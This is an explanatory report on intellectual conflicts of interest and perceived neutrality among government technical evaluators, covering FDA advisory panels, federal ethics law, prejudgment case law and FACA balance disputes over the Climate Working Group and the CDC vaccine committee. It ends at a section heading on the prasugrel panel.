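# Intellectual conflicts of interest and perceived neutrality in government technical evaluators

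## What is an intellectual conflict of interest, and how does it differ from a financial one?

In November 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its invitation to Curt Furberg, a professor of public health, to sit on a panel about the heart risks of a family of arthritis painkillers. Furberg had told the press that one of them, Pfizer's Bextra, was no different from Vioxx, which its maker had pulled from the market that September. According to Fox News' *Bextra Critic Banned From FDA Meeting*, he said the agency's reason was that "I had expressed my views publicly."

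People in medicine and government say an expert has an *intellectual conflict of interest* when the expert's earlier views, publications or advocacy, rather than money, may keep them from judging a question fairly. This accusation is awkward for government bodies that rule on technical questions, because they need people who know a subject well, and those people have usually reached some conclusions about it. Advisers on drugs and reviewers of chemical risks have faced the accusation for decades, and the government offices that now test AI models face it too.

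Technical evaluators work under different terms. Career staff have permanent jobs at an agency and usually make the decision. Part-time advisers sit on *advisory committees*, groups of outside experts whose advice the agency does not have to follow. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also hire outside scientists only to peer review a single document, such as a draft assessment of a chemical. The FDA had invited Furberg back by the time the painkiller panel met in February 2005, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA May Allow Furberg To Participate In COX-2 Advisory Committee*. The panel voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra on the market. The agency's staff reviewed the evidence themselves and still asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, as the FDA (2005) explained that April. So a biased adviser can do less direct damage than a biased official, though the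 public sees much more of an adviser's objectivity or lack of it.

### The 1992 definition

The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter that an Institute of Medicine committee wrote in 1992 after studying the FDA's advisers, gives a good definition of the underlying problem, which it calls *intellectual bias*. A member has this bias when the member is "so convinced about the right answer" to a scientific question, or so clearly identified with one view, that he or she cannot approach the matter with an open mind, or does not appear able to.

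That definition links two causes to two effects. Conviction is a state of mind, while identification with a view is a matter of reputation, and a person can be known for a view and still have an open mind. Similarly, an adviser may weigh the evidence fairly and still fail to persuade outsiders that she did. *Perceived neutrality* is the extent to which those affected believe an evaluator is impartial, whether or not the evaluator is.

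The committee knew that many scientists called this problem a conflict of interest, but it avoided the term for a legal reason. Section 208 of the US criminal code forbids federal employees, including part-time advisers, from taking part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. The ban covers even a single share of stock. An agency can grant a written *waiver*, which removes the adviser's criminal liability. Section 208 does not cover opinions, so an adviser who could not entertain some hypothesis "however convincing the evidence" would not violate it by voting on a question that depended on that hypothesis. Calling that adviser's problem a conflict of interest would wrongly suggest that the ban and the waiver apply.

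The committee thought intellectual bias was uncommon among FDA advisers because scientists are trained to be sceptical and advisory committees form their advice collectively. It still recommended that the agency screen for such bias. It offered no data on how common the bias was, and admitted that the topic had come into focus only near the end of its study.

### Belief, publication, advocacy and career

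The term "intellectual conflict of interest" is often used for four different things. The simplest is a *belief*, which is what an expert thinks is true, whether or not anyone else knows it. For example, a toxicologist may have suspected for twenty years that a solvent causes cancer without ever writing about it.

A *published position* is a belief that the expert has put on the record. Publication has the advantage that other people can read the reasons and attack them, but the expert then loses some face by changing course. Sandra Kweder, then acting director of the FDA's office of new drugs, defended Furberg's removal on this ground. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Member Removed from Review of COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that she doubted anyone who had expressed a view, "and especially written a paper on it," could come to the meeting and be objective. Furberg replied that he had collected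 evidence to contribute to the debate: "I drew a conclusion and I'm off."

A *role in an advocacy group* adds a duty to an organisation that wants a particular result. In 2011, Sidney Wolfe distinguished between two such cases in *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting*. As an FDA adviser, he had stood aside four times when his group had a petition pending against the product, but he objected when the agency moved to exclude him over a rating in the group's newsletter.

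The last is a *career stake in a theory*, where an expert's reputation, grants and post depend on one idea being right. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, give the extreme case of William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. McBride became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same, falsified data to prove it, and lost his medical licence. The case shows that attachment to a theory can corrupt a scientist, but not how often this happens.

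Money differs from these four in three respects, though by varying amounts.

| What the expert has | Can they give it up? | Does it have an amount? | Does it come with the expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the drug's maker | Yes, by selling them | Yes | No |
| A belief | Not at will | Only a degree of confidence | Nearly always |
| A published position | They can retract it, but the record stays | No | Often, since experts publish |
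| A role in an advocacy group | Yes, by resigning | No, unless a salary goes with it | Sometimes |
| A career stake in a theory | Rarely, short of changing fields | Partly, through grants and patents | Often, among leading researchers |

These differences make financial conflicts easier to regulate than intellectual ones. An agency can ask a cardiologist to sell her shares, and it can allow holdings below a set amount. If she refuses to sell, it can probably find another cardiologist who owns none. But it can't ask her to stop believing what she has learned, and if it excludes everyone who has studied Bextra, its panel will know less about the drug.

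The line between intellectual and financial conflicts is not sharp. An advocacy role is much like a financial interest in that a person can give it up. A career stake usually involves money. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues, for example, describe a researcher who identifies a receptor involved in cancer and becomes convinced of its importance, a conviction that also brings promotion, funding and perhaps a patent. They prefer to think of a spectrum, on which some interests are partly financial and others, such as religious ones, are entirely non-financial.

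### Why a strong prior view is not yet a bias

Belief is the hardest of the four to handle, because every competent panel member has some. A *strong prior view* is a confident belief that someone holds before examining the evidence under review. Whether it amounts to a bias depends on what the person then does with the evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes the distinction exact:

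posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. "Prior" means before the new evidence and "posterior" means after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a drug is unsafe, which is odds of 4 to 1. A new trial then reports results that are ten times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is unsafe. Her odds that it is unsafe should fall to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, so she should now think that the drug is probably safe.

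Any bias would affect the likelihood ratio she uses. Suppose she hunts for faults in the unwelcome trial and persuades herself that its results are only twice as likely if the drug is safe as if it is not. Her odds that the drug is unsafe are then 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a probability of 67%. If she ignores the trial, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 80%. Her starting opinion is the same in all three versions, so a rule based only on that opinion would treat them alike.

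A colleague who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should respond to the same trial by cutting his odds to 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025, a probability of about 2%. Two honest reviewers can therefore read one trial correctly and end at 29% and 2%, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is biased. Both showed openness to the evidence by cutting their odds by a factor of ten. (Odds are the better comparison here, because in percentage points she moved 51 and he moved 18.) More evidence would bring their probabilities closer together. A second independent trial of the same strength would take her to about 4% and him to well under 1%.

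This lesson doesn't fully carry over to real panels, because a reviewer's starting point matters a great deal at the extremes. A reviewer who is 99.9% sure should drop only to about 99% after the trial, which will look to an onlooker like no movement. One who is 100% sure will never move, whatever the evidence, and has the closed mind that worried the 1992 committee.

An expert may also have already taken the evidence into account. Furberg's opinion of Bextra rested on his own analysis of trial data, which the FDA planned to present to the panel. Because his opinion already reflected those data, he would have been right not to revise it when he saw them again at the meeting. The formula also doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. A reviewer who treats a trial as weak evidence may be protecting her opinion, or she may have found a real flaw in the trial, and it takes another expert to check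 her reasons.

Reviewers' starting points also affect outcomes, even when nobody is biased. If panel members vote to withdraw a drug whenever they put the chance that it is unsafe above 20%, a reviewer who puts it at 29% votes to withdraw and a colleague who puts it at 2% votes to keep it. The choice of panel members therefore partly determines the result, which is a reason to seat people with different views even if one trusts all of them.

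### Is it a conflict of interest at all?

The usual definition of a conflict of interest, from a 2009 National Academies committee, is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. For a drug reviewer, the primary interest is getting the answer right. Money is the obvious secondary interest, but the definition's wording doesn't limit secondary interests to money, and scholars have argued over how broadly the definition applies.

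Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue for a narrow definition of conflict of interest. They begin with a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the science. They worry that once an ordinary scholarly commitment counts as a conflict, it can be treated as more serious than a payment. They propose three criteria for a real conflict: a person could in theory get rid of it, it pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and its influence can spread far beyond one individual. In their view, convictions and training don't meet these criteria. They are *interests*, which a panel should disclose and balance without excluding anyone.

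The law professor Marc Rodwin reaches a similar conclusion from legal history in *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?*, a debate with Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues (2018). He points out that the concept of conflict of interest began in the law of fiduciaries, people whom others trust to act on their behalf, and covered financial interests and divided loyalties. He argues that extending it to opinions makes it another word for bias. He adds that scholars reveal their commitments in their publications, where colleagues can attack them, while a researcher's finances often stay hidden.

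Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) dispute Bero and Grundy's arguments point by point in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They argue that any interest can compete with a duty, so a non-financial one can produce a conflict as readily as a payment can. Some researchers who study how doctors write treatment guidelines agree. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University told Healthy Debate (2012), a Canadian health policy site, that intellectual conflicts are "completely ubiquitous."

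*A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest* (Akl, Hakoum and colleagues, 2022), which Guyatt also co-authored, lists four kinds of intellectual interest: running a primary study, writing a review of such studies, sitting on a guideline panel, and stating an opinion in public. It doesn't treat any of these as a conflict in itself. A conflict arises when an interest creates a significant risk of improperly influencing someone in a specific duty, and Akl and colleagues judge that risk by the interest's relevance, nature, size and recency. This distinction is useful because it explains how Guyatt can find intellectual conflicts everywhere without wanting to exclude everyone from panels.

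Removability seems the weakest of Bero and Grundy's three marks, because how hard a risk is to remove has no bearing on how big it is. They accept that family ties can create conflicts, partly because people can reorganise their roles around them, but a panel can reorganise roles around an opinion too. Cochrane, a network that produces reviews of medical evidence, already does this. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues report that review authors who ran a trial may not help decide whether to include that trial or how far to trust it, but may work on the rest of the review.

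Predictability distinguishes the two better, but only partly. Bero and Grundy observe that a scientist who craves fame can find it on either side of a controversy. That is true of ambition in general, but a published position can make a particular adviser's leaning predictable. Anyone at the FDA could have guessed which way Furberg leaned on Bextra. Across a panel, experts with opposite convictions can offset each other if both camps have seats, whereas a manufacturer's money tends to favour its product.

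Their strongest point is that a company can pay for dozens of studies and hundreds of speakers, while one professor with a theory usually can't. Wiersma and colleagues reply by citing the religious objections that blocked US public funding for embryonic stem cell research, and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to satisfy their curiosity about the disease. Both are serious, but neither is a case of an expert misreading evidence, since the stem cell dispute was largely about values and Tuskegee was an abuse of the men themselves.

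Their point that intellectual and financial interests are entangled is more persuasive for technical evaluators. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe the EXCEL trial, which compared stents with bypass surgery for patients with disease of the left main coronary artery. The five-year death rate from any cause was higher with stents. In their account, the draft paper downplayed this, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. The cardiologists who insert stents had a professional stake in the result, and the manufacturer had paid for the trial and employed some of the authors, so nobody can say how much each interest influenced the wording.

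The available data don't show whether financial or intellectual interests bias panels more. There is strong evidence that industry funding tilts research towards the sponsor, but the evidence is thinner for guideline panels, which resemble FDA committees more closely. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest, but the 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 1.69) includes no effect. Only a few observational studies have examined non-financial interests, and other researchers have rarely replicated them. This evidence is too limited to conclude that intellectual interests are harmless, or that they are as harmful as financial ones.

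Bero and Grundy say the label "intellectual conflict of interest" draws attention away from money. They think that if everything is a conflict, the problem starts to look insoluble and people lose the will to regulate payments. Wiersma and colleagues call this worry "anxiety rather than evidence" and think the opposite effect is just as plausible, but neither side has tested which effect occurs.

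A related worry, that agencies will use the label selectively, has better support. Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, reported that the FDA could not name any adviser it had told to stand aside for being enthusiastic about a product. This is weaker evidence than a full count would be. Still, 19 participants in the painkiller meeting had financial conflicts and took part under waivers, while Furberg at first lost his seat because of his opinion. Wiersma and colleagues and Akl and colleagues, who are on opposite sides of the dispute, both raise this concern too.

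Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should follow from calling something a "conflict." If a conflict is a risk that somebody should examine and perhaps manage, then some published positions and most career stakes qualify, and Bero and Grundy's preferred remedies, openness and balance, are ways to manage them. Under section 208, however, a person with a conflict is presumed to be barred from taking part unless an official signs a waiver, and extending that rule to opinions would disqualify nearly everyone worth consulting.

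## What does US law say about experts who have already made up their minds?

Congress has never applied section 208 to opinions, and no general federal statute bars an official or adviser merely for holding a strong prior view. Several weaker rules bear on such views. Agencies can extend an ethics regulation on relationships to cover opinions. Judges have developed a doctrine of *prejudgment*, which bars some officials who have decided a matter before the proceeding meant to decide it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) regulates the mix of members on an advisory committee but sets few conditions for individual members.

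### The criminal ban and its waivers

Section 208 applies when an employee takes part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter," such as a decision on one drug. An agency may therefore appoint a cardiologist who owns shares in drug companies, then check for conflicts whenever it learns what her committee will discuss. If it finds one, she either recuses herself from that item or gets written permission to take part.

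The 1992 National Academies chapter and GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, set out the tests for permission. The last row of the table gives the equivalent under the impartiality rule, the next strictest rule.

| Permission | Who can get it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208(b)(1) waiver | Any federal employee | The interest is not so substantial that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's services |
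| Section 208(b)(2) exemption | Everyone with a given type of interest | The interest is too remote or too inconsequential to affect those services |
| Section 208(b)(3) waiver | Members of FACA advisory committees | The need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict |
| Appearance authorization, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 | Any federal employee | The government's interest in having the person take part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of its programs |

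The (b)(3) test takes account of how useful the adviser is. A statistician with a large holding in a drug company might fail the (b)(1) test and still get a (b)(3) waiver, if the FDA can show that it needs her at the meeting. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, had issued no (b)(2) exemptions when the 1992 committee reported. It has since exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies involved in a case, so owning a single share no longer keeps anyone out of a meeting, although section 208 technically covers it.

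Agencies generally have to publish their waivers. The FDA must also disclose the type, nature and size of an adviser's financial interest at least 15 days before the meeting. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally forbid them from disclosing appearance authorizations in the same way. Outsiders can therefore see how the FDA handled an adviser's shares, but generally not doubts about her impartiality.

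### The impartiality rule

The impartiality rule, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, is part of the standards of conduct for the whole executive branch, including part-time advisers. An employee who breaks it risks discipline but not prosecution.

The rule mainly concerns matters that involve specific parties, such as one company's application. An employee should consider standing aside if he or she has a "covered relationship" with a party or a party's representative. Covered relationships include those with close relatives, business partners, anyone the employee worked for within the past year, and any organisation in which the employee is an active participant. Acting as an advocacy group's spokesperson counts as active participation, but paying its dues does not. The employee then has to ask whether the circumstances would lead "a reasonable person with knowledge of the relevant facts" to question his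 or her impartiality. This is a legal version of perceived neutrality, but it assumes an observer who is fair-minded and knows the facts, which is not true of many real observers.

A toxicologist who left Pfizer eight months ago has a covered relationship with the company that will end in four months. The beliefs she formed there about its drugs may last much longer.

The list of relationships does not include opinions. A note to the rule states that nothing in it suggests an employee should stay out of a matter because of political, religious or moral views, but the note does not mention scientific views. The rule also has a catch-all, under which an employee who is concerned that a circumstance not on the list would raise a question about impartiality should go through the same process. If an agency excludes an adviser for a published opinion, as the FDA has done, the catch-all is its best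 legal basis. It is not a firm one, because the Office of Government Ethics has advised that an employee who chooses not to use the catch-all commits no ethical lapse.

If a reasonable person would have doubts, an agency official can still authorize the employee to take part. The rule lists six factors for that decision:

- the nature of the relationship
- the effect of the matter on the other person's finances
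- the importance of the employee's role, including how much discretion it carries
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of giving the work to someone else
- any change in the employee's duties that would reduce the doubt

The first two make little sense for an opinion, which involves no other person and no finances, but the other four apply well. For instance, an agency could use them to let an outspoken cardiologist present data and answer questions while someone else votes.

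### Officials who prejudge a case

The law of prejudgment rests largely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people whose rights are at stake to an impartial decision-maker. Courts apply it differently to the two main kinds of agency decision. Agencies decide particular parties' cases through *adjudication*, much as courts do, and set general requirements for the future through *rulemaking*, much as legislatures do.

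The leading case on adjudication is *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had charged Cinderella with misleading students about its courses for models and airline stewardesses. A hearing examiner dismissed the charges, and the agency's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech urging newspaper publishers to refuse dubious advertisements, such as one promising women they could become airline hostesses by attending a charm school. The commissioners, including Dixon, then ruled against Cinderella.

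The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order and told the commissioners to decide again without Dixon. Its test was whether a disinterested observer could conclude that an official had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" of a particular case before hearing it, so a challenger doesn't have to prove what was in the official's mind. The court ruled this way even though Dixon's vote was not needed for a majority, because nobody can measure one member's influence on the others.

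The judges did not expect regulators to come to a case without opinions. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court had let commissioners decide a case about a pricing system they had already told Congress was illegal. The Court found that their earlier investigation did not prove their minds were "irrevocably closed," and it saw no reason to treat experience in an industry as a handicap. Those commissioners had formed an opinion about a general practice, whereas Dixon seemed to have made up his mind about the charges against one school.

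### Why the standard is lower for rulemaking

In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already attacked such advertising in speeches, interviews and letters. Advertisers sued to remove him from the proceeding, and a trial judge applied the *Cinderella* test and disqualified him. The D.C. Circuit reversed in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). Judge Edward Tamm, who had also written the *Cinderella* opinion, held that a court should disqualify a commissioner from rulemaking only on a clear and convincing showing of an "unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding."

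The court set a lower standard mainly because the two cases involved different kinds of fact. *Cinderella* concerned what one school had told its students, which witnesses could establish at a hearing. The children's rule depended on questions such as how well young children understand the purpose of an advertisement, and on what the government ought to do about it. Answering them mixes evidence with prediction and policy. Tamm also argued that policymakers need to discuss policy in public. An agency can't propose a rule without first forming a tentative opinion that something is wrong.

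In terms of Bayes' rule, the test disqualifies an official who is 100% sure, because no evidence could change that official's mind, but not one who starts out 95% sure. This distinction is sound in theory, since only the first official makes the proceeding pointless, but a challenger can seldom prove which kind of official they face. In *C & W Fish Co. v. Fox* (1991), the D.C. Circuit refused to disqualify a fisheries official who had called for a ban on a type of net before he took office and then imposed one. The judges thought that disqualifying every administrator with opinions about an agency's direction would make policy impossible.

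One of the rare successful challenges was *Nehemiah Corp. v. Jackson* in 2008. The secretary of housing had told a reporter that his department meant to approve a rule by the end of the year even if it received critical comments. A federal judge in California concluded that the secretary should not have taken part in the rulemaking. The key evidence was his statement that the comments would not matter, which went well beyond having an opinion on the rule.

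Suppose Furberg had been the FDA's commissioner in 2004 instead of its adviser. A decision to withdraw Bextra would have been an adjudication, because it would have settled one company's right to sell one drug. His statement that Bextra was no different from Vioxx would then have looked much like Dixon's speech. If the agency had instead been writing a general rule on warning labels for painkillers, the same statement would almost certainly not have disqualified him.

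### Staff and advisers

Dixon and Pertschuk both had votes on the final decision, but courts have been much less willing to apply prejudgment law to people who inform the decision-maker. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to a workplace limit on lead, the industry objected that the Labor Department had used outside consultants who testified for the limit and then helped the agency weigh the evidence. The D.C. Circuit saw no reason to treat the consultants differently from employees, who may both argue for a rule and help write it. In formal, trial-like adjudications, however, federal law bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on its decision.

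An advisory committee is a further step from the final decision because the agency can ignore its advice, and that distance can make its members' conflicts harder to challenge in court. Cigarette manufacturers sued over an FDA committee that had reported on menthol, arguing that three members had conflicts because they had worked for makers of stop-smoking products and testified against the tobacco industry. A trial judge agreed in 2014 and barred the agency from using the report. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit vacated that decision without deciding whether the advisers had conflicts. It held that the companies lacked *standing*, the concrete injury a plaintiff needs to sue, because any harm from the advice was too remote or speculative.

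*Cinderella*'s reasoning about influence would seem to apply to advisers too, since a persuasive member can sway a panel, which can then sway an agency. But the doctrine protects a party's right to an impartial judge, and advisers aren't judges. For advisers, Congress chose to regulate the committee as a whole.

### FACA's two demands

Congress passed FACA in 1972 because it worried that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public could not see what they did. The act requires charters, public notice and open meetings. It also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. There must also be safeguards to ensure that the committee's advice comes from its independent judgment and is not inappropriately influenced by the official who appoints the members or by any special interest.

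A strong view is not a defect under either demand. A committee could be balanced if its members were firmly convinced of different things, and might not be if they were open-minded but shared the same narrow background. Agencies can avoid both demands by consulting a body that the act does not cover, such as a group made up entirely of federal employees. The FDA has used expert panels that its officials say fall outside the act.

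Judges long doubted that they could enforce the balance requirement. FACA gives nobody an explicit right to sue, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on challenging agencies. The APA exempts from review decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, and courts apply that exemption when they find no meaningful standard to judge by. "Fairly balanced" is vague. A committee on food poisoning could include growers, packers, shops, microbiologists, doctors and shoppers, and the act doesn't specify which of these groups' points of view count.

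A similar case arose in 1989, when Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged a government committee on microbes in food because it had no consumer advocate. Public Citizen lost because only one of the three D.C. Circuit judges thought the committee was unlawfully unbalanced. Another thought it was balanced enough, and the third thought the question was not one for a court to decide. Later courts disagreed about whether judges could review a committee's balance. The Fifth Circuit held in 1999 that they could, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2008, in a case about trade advisers, that they could not. In 2020 the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, a case about the EPA's exclusion of grant holders, that they could. This helps explain why the plaintiffs in both recent disputes sued in Boston.

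Even a plaintiff who wins may get little, because the committee has often reported and disbanded by the time a court rules. In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order that barred the government from using a report on an endangered fish because the committee behind it had broken FACA. The D.C. Circuit has been more cautious, and in 1998 it called such an order a remedy of last resort.

### The Climate Working Group

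In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited the researchers John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write a review of climate science. All five were well known for criticising mainstream findings on the severity of climate change. They worked without public notice or open meetings. The Energy Department released their report in July 2025, the same day the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The proposal relied on the report.

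The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, arguing that the group was in effect an advisory committee but had no charter, open meetings or balanced membership. The Energy Department answered that FACA did not apply because officials had assembled the group only to exchange facts and information. Wright dissolved the group in September, and the government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. In the report's foreword, Wright had written that he chose the members for their rigour and honesty and exerted no control over their conclusions.

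Wright's defence addresses FACA's rule against inappropriate influence better than its balance requirement. An official who never touches a draft may satisfy the influence rule, at least on its surface. But choosing five people who are all known to lean the same way largely settles the tone of the result, which is the problem the balance requirement exists to prevent. FACA requires balance within each committee, not across all the advice a government receives. Supporters therefore can't satisfy it by arguing that the group was a counterweight to the larger bodies that assess climate science, which rarely seat such critics.

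Judge William Young rejected the department's claim of exemption because a group that writes a report to influence policy does more than exchange facts. In January 2026 he ruled that the department had violated FACA. The government had not disputed that the group lacked open meetings and a balanced membership, so the ruling did little to settle how a court should measure balance when the parties dispute it.

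By then the group no longer existed, so a court could not change its membership. The suit still forced the department to release the group's emails. More than 85 climate scientists had also published a long rebuttal of the report. When the EPA completed its repeal in February 2026, it relied on arguments about its powers under the Clean Air Act and said it was not relying on the report. Nobody can separate the lawsuit's effect from that of the scientific criticism.

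### The CDC's vaccine committee

The second dispute went further, because the committee was still sitting and its advice had legal force. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient.

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. He cited past investigations, including a 2009 inspector general's report that found errors or omissions in nearly all the disclosure forms of the CDC's advisers. Most of that evidence was old, and an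 omission on a form does not necessarily mean that an adviser hid a payment. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* later that year that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Section 208 already provided a narrower remedy than dismissal, under which a member with a stake in one vaccine would stand aside when the committee discussed it.

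Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. That year the new committee voted to drop flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and to end the routine recommendation of COVID vaccines. It also voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination of most newborns to individual decisions. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP.

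The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged all of this in federal court in Boston. They argued that most of the committee's new members lacked expertise in vaccines and shared Kennedy's hostility to them. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, critics noted that one appointee had claimed without evidence that COVID vaccines cause miscarriages. The government, in its *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), maintained that ACIP was fairly balanced, citing members with advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

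A preliminary question was whether FACA still covered ACIP. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court had remarked that another health panel ceased to be an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. Judge Brian Murphy asked both sides about this in a February 2026 *Scheduling Order*. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the plaintiffs replied that ACIP's recommendations trigger insurance coverage only after the CDC's director adopts them. Both sides agreed that FACA applied. If the *Braidwood* remark is right, Congress can take an advisory committee out of FACA by making its recommendations binding, which ends the balance requirement even though the committee's membership then matters more.

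#### How the judge measured balance

In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) ruled on 16 March 2026 that the plaintiffs were likely to win their challenge to ACIP's membership. To avoid the vagueness of "fairly balanced", he started with the committee's function. ACIP's charter requires members to know immunization practice and public health, or to have expertise in using vaccines, in vaccine research, or in assessing vaccine safety and effectiveness. He then compared each appointee's record with that list.

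Murphy found that only six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines, even on the most generous reading. Two of the six had joined after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and he assumed they were qualified without examining their experience. Of the 13 members he did examine, nine fell short. Six of the nine, including a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon, had no relevant experience in the record. The other three had some. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, but only months before his appointment or around the time of it. Robert Malone had worked on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy thought too long ago.

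Murphy also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the new members. Earlier appointments took about two years and involved a broad call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. The new ones took less than four months. The government didn't publish a notice in the Federal Register or follow the committee's membership balance plan, which federal regulations required until December 2025. The government argued that the regulations weren't binding, but Murphy treated the departures from them as strong evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to FACA.

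He concluded that a committee of non-experts could not represent a fair balance of views within the relevant scientific community, because its members did not represent views from that community at all. This reasoning makes the law much easier to enforce, since a judge can count publications and read a charter more reliably than he can identify the range of opinions in a field. But expertise is only a proxy for balance. For example, a panel of 15 vaccine specialists who agreed on everything would pass the part of the test that the new ACIP failed.

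The finding was also provisional. Murphy acknowledged that the appointees might have more relevant experience than he had seen, since the government had offered only the short biographies on ACIP's website. At least one of his judgments is open to dispute. He counted Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist with more than two decades of research on infectious disease, as lacking expertise because none of her work in the record concerned vaccines.

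Murphy decided the case on expertise and process, so he didn't rule on whether Kennedy had exerted inappropriate influence by picking people who agreed with him, which was the claim closest to intellectual bias. He also didn't decide whether the old members' conflicts had justified their dismissal. The ruling therefore gives future plaintiffs a way to challenge unqualified committees, but little guidance on committees of qualified people whom an official chose for their opinions.

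#### The appeal

Murphy's order suspended the 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the January schedule, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026). The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Its lawyer told the First Circuit on 6 October 2026 that the order had stopped ACIP from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. The committee had cancelled two meetings since March and was likely to lose a third later in October, according to Raymond's Reuters report, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, replied that the order protected public health.

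The appeals judges seemed more troubled by the remedy than by the finding of imbalance. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorised Murphy to block the appointees, and that it was hard to know "what harm this relief was designed to address." The difficulty arises partly because FACA requires balance of the committee as a whole, so a finding of imbalance does not identify which members should be removed. Murphy's order blocked all 13 appointees he had examined, including the four whose experience he had not found lacking. A judge could instead order an agency to add members or repeat the selection, but either would bring a court closer to choosing the government's advisers. No ruling from the First Circuit had been reported by early December 2026, and the vaccine committee's status remained unresolved.

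## How has the FDA treated advisers who had taken a public position?

No statute covers opinions, so the FDA has largely had to decide for itself how to treat advisers who have publicly taken a side. The committee that defined intellectual bias in 1992 recommended, in the National Academies chapter, that the FDA routinely ask advisers about their research interests and "publicly stated positions on scientific issues." It thought the agency might need to ask specifically about positions taken before a regulator or a court, and it accepted that the agency would depend heavily on advisers' own answers.

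The committee recommended that a member who "has demonstrated a lack of objectivity" on an issue not take part in discussing it. It said the agency should decide whether a member could take part if his or her answers revealed only a possibility of bias. The commissioner, it said, should rule on individual cases after consulting the director of the relevant FDA centre, such as the one that reviews drugs.

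The committee also wanted to limit members to three roles: full participation with a vote, exclusion, or appearing as a witness. The witness role suits someone such as a trial's lead investigator, who has information the voters need but shouldn't judge her own work. Under this proposal, the FDA would seat her where she doesn't look like a voting member and tell the public why she isn't voting. The committee saw "some disadvantage" in creating more roles to match every degree of partiality.

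It did not explain how an official can tell when a public position amounts to a demonstrated lack of objectivity. The FDA's own criteria, which date from the early 1990s, did little to clarify this. Rawson's *The Prasugrel Backlash* reports that they ran to seven paragraphs, and that the agency admitted they were vague and left staff to judge each case separately.

### Sanjay Kaul and the prasugrel panel

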